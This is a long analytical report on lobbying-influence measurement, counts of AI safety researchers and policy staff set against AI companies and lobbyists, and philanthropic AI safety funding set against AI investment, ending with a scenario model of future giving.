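Early results covered 15 issues. Of the groups towards which the Commission had moved, 73% represented a section of society, such as farmers or chemical companies, and 27% promoted a cause, such as environmental protection. But the success rates were almost equal, at 52% for sectional groups and 50% for cause groups. Cause groups had a smaller share of the successes because fewer of them took part. These rates don't show that either kind of group was influential. If groups are split evenly on either side of the Commission's starting position, about half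 will see it move their way even if it ignores them all.

Klüver (2009) checked Wordfish against hand coding and against Wordscores, an older program that needs sample texts whose positions are already known. The results correlated highly, though the comparison covered only one case. Bunea and Ibenskas later questioned whether the technique suited interest groups. Klüver (2015) replied that none of their objections prevented researchers from using it successfully.

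Wordfish puts every text on a single dimension, but a group might want strict testing and weak liability in the same bill. It also ignores word order, so it treats "we support licensing and oppose exemptions" the same as "we oppose licensing and support exemptions". Because of these limits, people who score AI bills may still need to read them clause by clause.

### Three measures of the same groups

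If these methods measured the same thing, they would rank the same groups in roughly the same order. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, tested this on organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. They invited 680 organisations to a survey and got usable answers from 312. Each rated its own influence on a six-point scale and named the organisations it considered influential, which gave every organisation a reputation score. To measure preference attainment, they took 44 multiple-choice questions from official consultations on two bills and compared the organisations' answers with what parliament decided.

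The measures produced very different results. On preference attainment, organisations got the outcome they wanted in 61% of the cases where they had stated a preference. Yet more than half of the 312 organisations had no reputation for influence, meaning that no other respondent named them, while one received 118 mentions. Self-rated influence and reputation agreed modestly. Preference attainment showed no common trend with reputation and no consistent trend with self-ratings.

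The measures disagreed more sharply about money. Oeri and colleagues asked each organisation for its annual political budget, on a seven-step scale from under 5,000 Swiss francs to over a million. Each step up was associated with a self-rating 0.23 points higher, a better chance of being named by anyone, and, in the part of the model that predicts the number of mentions, about 57% more of them. But each step up was also associated with about 5% lower odds of attaining a preference, which compounds to odds about a quarter lower from the bottom of the scale to the top.

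The negative link between political budget and preference attainment disappeared when the researchers replaced budget with the number of political staff, so it doesn't establish that spending money on politics backfires. They suggest that richer organisations may have relied more on public campaigns, which may work less well, or that the first drafts already contained what rich organisations wanted, so parliament could only take it away. Organisations may also raise their budgets when they expect to lose. Whatever the reason, a safety community with fast-growing funds could look more influential in surveys every year without getting any more of what it asks for.

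Dür recommends combining methods, because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. In one procedure, the researcher collects a group's view of its own influence and the views of other key players, then checks both by tracing the decision. But Dür offers no rule for what to do when the methods disagree, and the Swiss results suggest they often will.

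### Success without lobbying

Some groups get what they want while doing very little. In Dür's example, the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to its farm policy proposals and shape them accordingly. A researcher who looked for meetings and letters might find few and conclude that the lobbies had no influence.

*Structural lobbying power?* (2026) looked for this pattern by surveying interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. The leaders reported how actively their groups had lobbied on pandemic policies and on other policies, and how far they thought they had attained their goals. Larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little. On pandemic policy, business groups and economically more important sectors also had an advantage. The study describes this as a form of structural power, in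 which decisions automatically favour some economically important interests.

The leaders judged their own success, so some of the difference may come from leaders of large organisations thinking well of themselves, as the high-status American lobbyists did. If the finding holds, it supports Lukes and Haglund's view of business power.

### Do resources predict who wins?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the largest test of whether richer groups win more often. It followed 98 issues in US federal politics for about four years each. To avoid studying only famous fights, the researchers sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They grouped 2,221 advocates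 into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. About 40% of the advocates were government officials.

Advocates' resources predicted very little about their success. The researchers compared success with campaign donations, lobbying spending, membership, assets and number of former officials on the payroll. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale where 1 would mean a perfect match. When they compared the sides within each issue, the side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. Advocates defending existing policy were in a much better position, because nothing had changed on almost seven issues in ten by the end of the first Congress studied, and on six in ten after four years.

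Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win at least 60% of the time. But the lobbying comparison covers only 64 issues, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and the richer side's true win rate could be 60%.

Their main explanation for the weak link is that rich and poor groups often work together. In a successful campaign for federal money to help AIDS patients buy medicines, drug companies each paid $5,000 towards the lobbying costs and activist groups each paid $500. A group's own money can hardly predict its success when allies with such different amounts all get the same result. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) similarly found that policymakers respond to the structure of a conflict rather than to the resources of individual lobbying groups. For a small safety group, the resources of its side may therefore matter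 more than its own.

When one side mobilises, its opponents often do too, and their efforts can cancel out. If the two sides are evenly matched, resources would barely predict the winner even if effort mattered a great deal. In a contest function, that pattern would wrongly suggest an exponent near zero.

Evidence from Europe is less reassuring for groups without money. *Affluence congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* examined six policy issues and found that groups were more successful when they had more economic resources and when their positions matched public opinion. Money also helped groups take advantage of public support, but only up to a point. Six issues are a narrow base for conclusions, though climate policy may resemble AI policy more closely than the average issue in the American sample does, since over 70% of the issues in that sample never appeared on network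 television news. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues are revisiting the 98 American issues to see whether the original winners are still the winners and whether business has gained an advantage.

A more basic reply, which the American researchers partly accept, is that money may work by keeping issues off the agenda. They sampled issues that lobbyists were already working on, so their sample can't include a bill that no one dared to introduce. Existing policy may also reflect the victories of rich groups in earlier decades, in which case defending the status quo means defending those victories. One lobbyist told them about an ally in Congress who voted as the lobbyist wanted, which would have looked like evidence that money had no effect. But the ally made no effort to persuade colleagues, because he hoped to raise money from business and especially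 from high-tech companies.

Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues (2012), in *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?*, compared the same 98 issues with surveys that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and found no resemblance between the two agendas. Richer and poorer Americans had fairly similar priorities, so lobbyists were not simply pursuing the concerns of the rich. Businesses make up 90 to 95% of the 100 most active lobbying organisations, according to Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). These findings show that organised groups bring different issues to Washington from those the public worries about, but not that money removed any particular issue. To show that, a researcher would need to find proposals that officials considered and dropped, and then trace why.

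### When a stronger actor wanted the same thing

All these methods face the counterfactual problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the group had done nothing. The reversion point doesn't solve it, because it is what happens if the legislature makes no decision, and the legislature might have made a decision without the group.

In the earlier example, the law is at 40 and the alternative is no rules, so the safety group gained 40 points. If the governor had insisted on a law at 40 from the beginning, the group changed nothing. If the legislature would have settled on 25 without the group, the group moved the outcome by 15 points. If industry would otherwise have killed the bill, all 40 points depended on the group's work. Preference attainment gives the same score in all three cases because the published text and the group's stated position are the same.

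Even a perfect answer to the counterfactual question can mislead. Suppose a trade union federation and a safety group both ask for a clause, and the sponsor would have accepted it from either. The clause would survive if only one of them were absent, so by this test neither had any influence, although the clause would not exist if neither had asked for it. Crediting each with the whole clause would count it twice.

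Klüver accepts that preference attainment measures success, which is Barry's sum of influence and luck. She argues that luck should not produce a systematic pattern across many groups and issues, so any such pattern probably reflects influence. That works if luck is random. But a safety group that usually sides with a large AI company that favours regulation would have an excellent record even if lawmakers listened only to the company. To separate the group's influence from its luck, a researcher would have to look at decisions on which the group and the company disagreed, or establish what the company wanted before the group first spoke to it.

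## How many people work on AI safety, and how does the number compare with the wider field?

The estimates of about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 come from Stephen McAleese's posts on the community's forums. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Only some of these people work on policy and so bear directly on policy leverage. Writers in the community were still linking to the 2025 count in July 2026, and McAleese does not appear to have published a newer one.

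### How McAleese counts

McAleese lists organisations, estimates how many full-time-equivalent staff at each one work on AI safety, and adds up the results. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, such as studying what happens inside a model, and non-technical work is almost everything else. For the 2025 count, McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made "an intuitive guess", according to a reply to a reader.

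The 2022 post's estimate was 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). The 2025 lists contain 604 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs at active organisations, with no ranges. By these figures, the field tripled from 363 to 1,093, slightly more growth than the familiar rounded totals imply.

McAleese also fitted curves to the data, which gave growth since 2010 of 21% a year for technical FTEs and roughly 30% for non-technical ones. These rates are less reliable than the totals because they are based on the assumption that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, is counted as 30 people in 2010, the year the company was founded. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's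 figure was too high. Inflated early figures make later growth look slower. The 2022 estimate of 28% a year was based on the assumption that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing, so the drop to 21% is not evidence of a slowdown. The technical totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 30% a year between those dates.

But the 2025 lists include organisations that the 2022 lists missed. The non-technical total rose by 403 FTEs. Organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later account for 195 FTEs, and growth at organisations on both lists accounts for another 90. A further 128 work at organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body founded in 2018. (These figures add up to 413, 10 more than the rise, because the 2022 total included 10 unnamed "other" researchers.) If the missing organisations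 had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025, non-technical work grew by a factor of 2.3, not 5.7. They have probably grown since 2022, so the true figure should be between the two.

Readers pointed to possible errors in both directions. One noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising, with the 2016 estimate for technical researchers going from under 50 to over 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese tends to discover people years after they enter the field, the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from the new assumption about past staffing. In the other direction, someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that McAleese credits with 25 non-technical FTEs, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

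Figures for the years between the two counts are even less certain. In a 2024 forum reply about the figure of 400, McAleese applied 28% growth to the 2022 total and got 580. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives about 650 for 2023 and 900 for 2024. These estimates are too far apart to show whether growth sped up or slowed from year to year.

### Universities, companies and governments

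McAleese probably misses the most people in universities, because he counts people at organisations known for safety work. He could easily miss an academic in an ordinary computer science department who spends half the week testing whether language models deceive their users. Even well-known groups can be undercounted. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, while the 2025 list gives it 10.

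In late 2022, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, tried to allow for academic work. It averaged three estimates of technical FTEs. The first, from a database of organisations, was 196. The second, based on a guess at what fraction of academic research was relevant, was 580. The third was McAleese's own, slightly adjusted. Adding governance work brought the total to about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Because the average included McAleese's estimate, the total's match with McAleese's 400 is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would provide. 80,000 Hours also guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting roles, such as operations, which would have tripled the total.

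The 2025 lists include some company staff, so their total of 1,093 is closer to the wide count than to the narrow one. They include 110 FTEs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 136 at government bodies, mostly the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Excluding the companies leaves 983, and excluding the government bodies as well leaves 847.

The company figures are probably too low. McAleese counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic and says that counting only full-time safety teams may miss many people who do some safety work. The non-technical list includes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, an inconsistency that a reader pointed out. If 5% of Anthropic's current employees worked on safety, that would be about 265 people, enough to raise the wide count noticeably even if independent organisations hired no one.

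### Compared with AI companies and AI researchers

Staff numbers at the leading developers have grown much faster than the community. One of McAleese's readers put OpenAI's staff at about 300 in 2021 and 3,000 in 2025. The community had 400 people in 2022, so it was then about the same size as OpenAI or somewhat larger. By 2025 it was little more than a third as large. Its share of the two combined fell from 57% to 27%, though the first figure would be slightly lower if OpenAI grew during 2022. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026).

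Anthropic has grown even faster. Its workforce rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). There is no count of the AI safety community for either date. If the community grew by 40% a year throughout, the average rate between McAleese's two rounded totals, it had about 850 people at the first date and 1,540 at the second. The community's share of the combined headcount would then have fallen from nearly half to less than a quarter.

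Most of these employees build or sell AI systems and would never work on a bill, so the comparison is a poor measure of influence over legislation. It is more useful for judging whether safety research can keep up with what the companies produce.

The number of AI researchers worldwide is much harder to estimate. The 2022 post quotes Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who said that more than 100,000 researchers were working on making AI more capable. The community's 400 people equalled at most 0.4% of that number. McAleese thought the number would be far lower if it included only researchers who advance the state of the art. For 2025, the only evidence is indirect. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate, it reached about 283,000 by 2025, and the community's 1,100 people still equalled about 0.4% of it. Technical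 safety researchers alone would have fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. However, paper counts are a poor measure of the number of researchers, especially if each researcher now writes more papers.

### People who work on policy

McAleese's non-technical list covers more than policy work. It includes 20 FTEs at Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, and 15 at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants. Some technical staff also do policy work, as when a researcher who tests models briefs a minister on the results.

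The 2025 list labels each non-technical organisation by type. Organisations labelled "governance" or "advocacy" account for 302 FTEs, or 62% of the non-technical total. This share is a rough guide, since the "research" label includes the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that publishes on AI policy.

Lobbyists are the obvious group to compare them with. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 1,332 lobbyists reported working on such issues in 2022 (11% of all federal lobbyists) and 3,570 in 2025 (26%).

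The table below gives the community's policy staff as a share of policy staff and AI lobbyists combined. Each 2022 figure is a range. The low end counts only organisations on the 2022 list, and the high end adds policy organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the list, counted at their 2025 size.

| Policy staff included | FTEs, 2022 | FTEs, 2025 | Share, 2022 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
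| All governance and advocacy organisations | 34–109 | 302 | 2.5–7.6% | 7.8% |
| Excluding government bodies | 34–109 | 217 | 2.5–7.6% | 5.7% |
| Excluding government bodies and AI companies | 14–89 | 197 | 1.0–6.3% | 5.2% |
| Also excluding the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now Institute | 14–59 | 167 | 1.0–4.2% | 4.5% |

If every governance and advocacy organisation is counted, the share rose, though perhaps by very little. Without the British, European and American government bodies, it could have risen or fallen. A strict definition of the community would exclude the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mainly on AI's effects on society. The result is then a rise again, because both were missing from the 2022 list and account for much of the uncertainty about the 2022 share. Even the lowest estimate of the 2025 share is above the middle of the 2022 range, so a rise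 is somewhat more likely than a fall. The comparison with company staff gives a very different result.

The result is fragile because it depends on how total lobbying is measured. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since a lobbyist with five clients is probably doing more work than a lobbyist with one. Pairings rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years, faster than the number of lobbyists. As a share of pairings, the broadest count of the community went from between 2.0% and 6.1% to 4.7%, so even that count no longer shows a definite rise.

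The comparison also counts the community in FTEs but lobbyists by head. A lobbyist who spent most of the year on hospital payments and mentioned AI in one filing counts as much as one who worked only on AI. If the average AI lobbyist spent a tenth of their time on AI in 2025, the 3,570 lobbyists would amount to 357 FTEs, and the community's broadest share would be 46%. The trend would depend on whether lobbyists spent a larger part of their time on AI in 2025 than in 2022. Nobody has measured this, but it seems likely that they did, because Congress now gives AI much more attention.

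The keyword search misses some lobbying too. Tanglis and O'Grady note that a company may write "energy infrastructure" when it is lobbying about data centres. The search also counts many people who have no dispute with the safety community. Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association are among the clients with the most AI lobbyists, and most of the corporate activity came from outside the software industry. Someone lobbying over the use of AI in medical billing would probably not get involved in a dispute over testing the most powerful models. The disclosures rarely contain enough detail to exclude such people.

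McAleese's list covers the whole world, so it makes the community look larger in Washington than it is. The largest independent policy organisation on the list, the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40 FTEs, is British. In 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce alone hired 91 lobbyists who worked on AI among other issues, while all the organisations that McAleese labels "advocacy" had 79 FTEs worldwide. Corporate clients accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. The other 18% included unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so safety groups can account for only part of that share.

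### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount treats a new graduate and a former minister as equals. The output of individual researchers is very uneven, as the 2022 post showed with posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. The number of people who had written X posts in six months roughly followed a pattern called Lotka's law:

number of people = C / X^n,

where C is the number who had written one post. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, about 80 people had written one post, 16 had written two and 6 had written three. A few people had written far more.

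Doubling C doubles the number of people at every level, so total output doubles too. This holds only if newcomers are as productive as the people already there. A field that grows mainly by training students and career-changers will add more people at the bottom of the scale than at the top, at least for some years. Productivity may be even more uneven in policy work than in research, because one adviser whom a committee chair trusts can matter more than a dozen analysts whom nobody in the legislature knows. A headcount falls by one whether the field loses that adviser or an intern.

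AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, further weaken the link between staff and output. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) says that more people are now shipping software that once needed a full engineering team, though OpenAI sells such tools and so has a reason to make the change sound large. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to EconoTimes. Most of that rise may reflect growing demand, but it shows that a company's output can grow much faster than its staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, so a comparison of staff leaves out most of its spending.

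Safety groups can also use agents to read bills, draft comments on proposed rules or check how a clause would interact with existing law. This should help small organisations most where they must do a minimum amount of work to have any influence. A group of three that could never keep up with fifty state legislatures may now manage it. But industry lobbyists can buy the same tools, and often more of them. Agents also can't increase the number of meetings as easily as the number of memos, because legislators' aides have no more time than before. If every organisation can produce ten times as many briefings, the people whose calls aides return may matter more than they did in 2022, and a headcount doesn't show who they are.

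## How does AI safety funding compare with investment in AI?

Money pays for computing power and AI agents as well as staff, so funding totals include some resources that a headcount leaves out. Philanthropists have increased their giving to AI safety much faster than the community has added people, and they expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Investors and technology companies were also spending heavily on AI, so the community's share of funding depends on which spending is counted in the total.

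### What philanthropists give

By far the largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

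The 2026 figure counts commitments, some of which will be spent over several years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three. Assigning each grant to the years in which the recipient spends it would lower the figure for 2026 and raise those for 2027 and 2028. The increase came quickly. In March, Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization's AI giving might not grow dramatically that year.

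Adding up the public grants database gives the wrong trend. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of donors, found $409 million of 2025 grants in the two relevant funds but only $287 million for 2026 by the autumn. The database did not yet include several very large grants, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) explained that the database also generally leaves out money that Coefficient Giving advises other donors to give. Those donors supplied about 15% of what Coefficient Giving raised or directed across all causes in 2024.

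Manifund lists 13 funders in all. Many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | The 2025 figure includes $85m from a fund for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate; no list of grants as of 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Longview has taken down the page with the 2026 target |
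| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The 2026 figure is an upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Takes no money from major AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Includes some grants outside AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Some of this money also appears in other rows |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

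The totals count some dollars twice. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which also appears among the smaller funders because it makes its own grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, belongs only in the wide count. Without it, the 2026 total is about $1.6 billion, still 2.8 times the 2025 total.

Figures for 2023 are rougher. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $73 million in 2022. If its 2023 total lay between that and the $168 million of 2024, adding $33 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 to 6 million from the Long-Term Future Fund gives roughly $110 million to $210 million. The overview also estimated that four AI companies were spending $32 million a year on their own safety teams. It multiplied the likely size of each team by a typical salary and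 doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. That money belongs in the wide count, and the amount must be far larger now, since the estimate gave Anthropic only 164 employees.

Estimates of total AI safety funding are hard to reconcile. Coefficient Giving has estimated that donors gave $9 to 15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024, which could be more than Manifund's estimate for 2025, even though the largest donor roughly doubled its giving between those two years. The two estimates probably use different definitions of the field, so combining them in one series could make rapid growth look like a decline.

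At launch, Manifund's Trace database listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003 (*Announcing Trace*). The amount expected for 2026 alone is about two-thirds of that total. But Manifund used AI to sort most grants by cause and guessed the totals of donors that don't publish theirs.

### How much of it goes to policy

Only part of this money pays for attempts to change policy. Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million in 2025, according to the organization's job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Its technical safety team gave $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Berger had called the 2024 rate of technical spending too slow.

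It's unclear whether the $351 million total includes the $140 million in policy grants, because its description doesn't mention policy. If the total includes them, policy made up about 40% of Coefficient Giving's AI funding in 2025. If not, the funding was about $491 million and policy's share was 29%. Less than $140 million reached people who brief legislators or draft bills, because the team also funds basic research on strategy, tests of AI models and methods for checking that countries keep to an agreement.

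There is no matching policy figure for 2024, so the tripling of technical grants doesn't show how much policy work grew. The 2026 figure will also be hard to compare with 2025, because Coefficient Giving has created a separate team for US AI policy. The older team, now called AI Governance & International Policy, will gradually hand over its American grants, so its total could fall while spending on policy rises. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* tells applicants that each new grantmaker will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Five people allocating $30 million each would grant more than the old team did in 2025.

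### The ratios

Investment in AI companies grew about as fast as safety funding. James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, reported that companies making generative AI applications, which produce text, code, images or sound, raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That was about double the total for all of 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about $109 billion. OpenAI's $120 billion round and Anthropic's $65 billion round made up 85% of the half-year total. Funding slowed to about $70 billion in the second quarter. If each remaining quarter matched that amount, the total for 2026 would be about $358 billion.

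Spending on data centres is larger but has probably grown more slowly. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* put capital expenditure on AI data centres at over $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 level, and cited a forecast of $1 trillion by 2027. Spending would have to grow by 71% a year to reach that forecast, which implies about $342 billion in 2025 and $585 billion in 2026. These two figures are interpolated between an estimate and a forecast, and the companies' accounts may show different amounts.

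| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic safety funding | $0.57bn | $1.85bn |
| Private funding of generative AI companies | $109bn | $358bn |
| AI data-centre spending | $342bn | $585bn |
| Safety funding per $1,000 of private funding | $5.20 | $5.18 |
| Safety funding per $1,000 of data-centre spending | $1.66 | $3.17 |

Safety funding nearly doubled as a share of data-centre spending. Coefficient Giving's own totals rose from $0.84 per $1,000 of data-centre spending in 2024 to $1.03 in 2025 and $1.71 in 2026. Safety funding barely changed relative to private funding, and without the OpenAI Foundation it fell 14%, to $4.48 per $1,000 of private funding.

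The private-funding ratio for 2026 also depends on how much companies raise in the second half of the year. Safety funding would be $4.25 per $1,000 of private investment if they raised as much as in the first half, and $8.51 if they raised nothing more. They could raise very little privately and still get plenty of money, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public. Private investment would then fall and the safety community's share would appear to jump, even though the companies would have more money than ever.

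### What the investment figures measure

Neither total passes the earlier test for a denominator. Data-centre spending buys chips and buildings, so it shows how much the industry has at stake in policy. In 2026, for example, a rule that made data centres 1% more expensive would cost their builders nearly $6 billion, over three times what all 13 safety funders expected to give. Companies would have good reason to lobby against such a rule, but data-centre spending doesn't measure how much they actually spend on lobbying and elections.

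Safety funding, the numerator, has the same problem. Redwood's $70 million will pay for research, and much of Epoch AI's money will pay for data and benchmarks. So the ratios compare two large sums that will mostly be spent on things other than policy. Like the comparison with company headcounts, they are a better guide to research than to policy.

Investment affects the community more directly by raising its costs. Coefficient Giving says some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. It has also encouraged its grantees to plan for higher salaries and more computing power. If those costs rose by half while funding tripled, the community could afford only twice as much work. Some of the growth in funding since 2024 has probably gone to higher pay for the same people.

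### A model of the money to come

The next increase could be much larger, because people who became rich from AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation holds equity worth $180 billion, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to an essay on the blog The Counterfactual. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post from July, models how much of this wealth might reach AI safety and how much the field could use.

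The model starts with the value of the assets, then estimates how much the owners can turn into cash, how much of that they give away each year, and how much of the giving goes to AI safety in a strict sense. Finally, it compares the result with what the field could spend responsibly. PierreChuzeville calls it a scenario rather than a forecast.

The main result uses only two sources of money:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's founders |
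|---|---|---|
| Assets | $221.5bn | $78.3bn |
| Annual funding for AI safety from 2028 | $3.17bn | $3.68bn |
| Annual funding as a share of assets | 1.4% | 4.7% |

The founders provide more money than the foundation, despite having a much smaller fortune, because the model assumes that a larger fraction of their fortune reaches AI safety each year. That seems plausible, since the foundation also funds medical research and civil society. Anthropic's other employees could add to the total, but the main result excludes their pool, which the model values at $10.9 billion.

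In the base case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035. It jumps because the model assumes that both the foundation and the founders can start selling large amounts of stock in 2028. If either starts selling two years later, about half of the money also arrives two years later.

The field can't use most of this money at first. In the model, the field can responsibly spend $0.92 billion in 2028, and about $20 billion of unused money builds up by the end of 2032. Spending capacity catches up with the $6.84 billion in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion in 2035, which requires average growth of 49% a year for seven years.

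The model's starting point looks too low. PierreChuzeville put the field's funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $0.35 billion that year. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the whole field could use in 2028 under the model. If the field could absorb the full $1.85 billion expected for 2026 and then grew by 49% a year, it would reach $6.84 billion in 2030 instead of 2033. But giving money out is easier than using it well, and some of those grants will take years to spend.

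### Why the field might struggle to spend it

People who can judge projects are scarce. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through gifts and investments, but relied on a tiny number of advisers. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $30 million each, it would take 228 grantmakers to direct $6.84 billion a year. The Counterfactual estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60.

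One reader doubted that the shortage was so severe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted money from other donors to reduce their dependence on Coefficient Giving, some could do useful work with more money but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some were waiting for a grantmaker to have time. How much money the field can absorb, and how soon, therefore depends partly on how good donors require projects to be.

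How much money AI safety can use also depends on what donors are willing to fund. The Counterfactual agrees that research can't absorb billions of dollars, but argues that films, advertising and political campaigns can, because those industries already exist. Funding them would get around the shortage of researchers but wouldn't guarantee results. The essay's own example, a well-reviewed documentary about AI, sold roughly 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. Large media campaigns also need someone to choose the message, and the community disagrees about what it should be.

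Some funders are trying to expand capacity before an expected increase in funding. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund for early-stage projects, which expects a large inflow of money and a shortage of organisations to receive it. Coefficient Giving similarly argues for spending more now because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money worth more to them today than in two years.

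### Depending on the companies' value

If the $6.84 billion a year arrived and the field could use it, it would equal $6.84 for every $1,000 spent on data centres, assuming data-centre spending of $1 trillion a year, or about twice the ratio for 2026. By the lower estimate, 29% of Coefficient Giving's funding went to policy in 2025. If the same share of the $6.84 billion did, policy work would receive almost $2 billion a year, 14 times what Coefficient Giving's policy team directed in 2025.

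But the money would rise and fall with the value of two companies that the community wants governments to regulate. If a new liability law cut Anthropic's value by 20%, its founders' annual giving would fall by about $0.74 billion in the model, more than all 13 funders gave in 2025. Even if no donor made a threat, a safety group that got most of its budget from the founders would know that its staff could lose their jobs if it won a strict law.

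The conflict of interest can also damage the community's reputation even when it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. If safety groups supported a rule that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, opponents could point out that the groups' funding would grow as a result. Officials couldn't easily tell whether the groups would have supported the rule anyway.

The largest source of the money depends on the scenario. Anthropic's founders provide 61% of it in the model's pessimistic case and 54% in the base case, while the OpenAI Foundation provides 57% in the optimistic case. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI programme, which covers cyber-resilience and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. The Counterfactual expresses doubt that anyone can rely on AI companies' own foundations to make AI go well.

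Once Anthropic's founders have sold shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere, a fall in the company's value no longer reduces the giving those proceeds will fund. In the model, they have to sell shares to fund anything, so their conflict of interest should be greatest before 2028 and shrink as they diversify. The conflict could last for decades if they sell only what they plan to give away each year.

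The community has already lost one large donor whose wealth disappeared. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, started in February 2022 and had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects by August. The exchange went bankrupt in November, and many recipients had to return money. Anthropic and OpenAI are very different businesses from FTX, but an organisation that triples its staff in reliance on one company's share price takes a similar risk.

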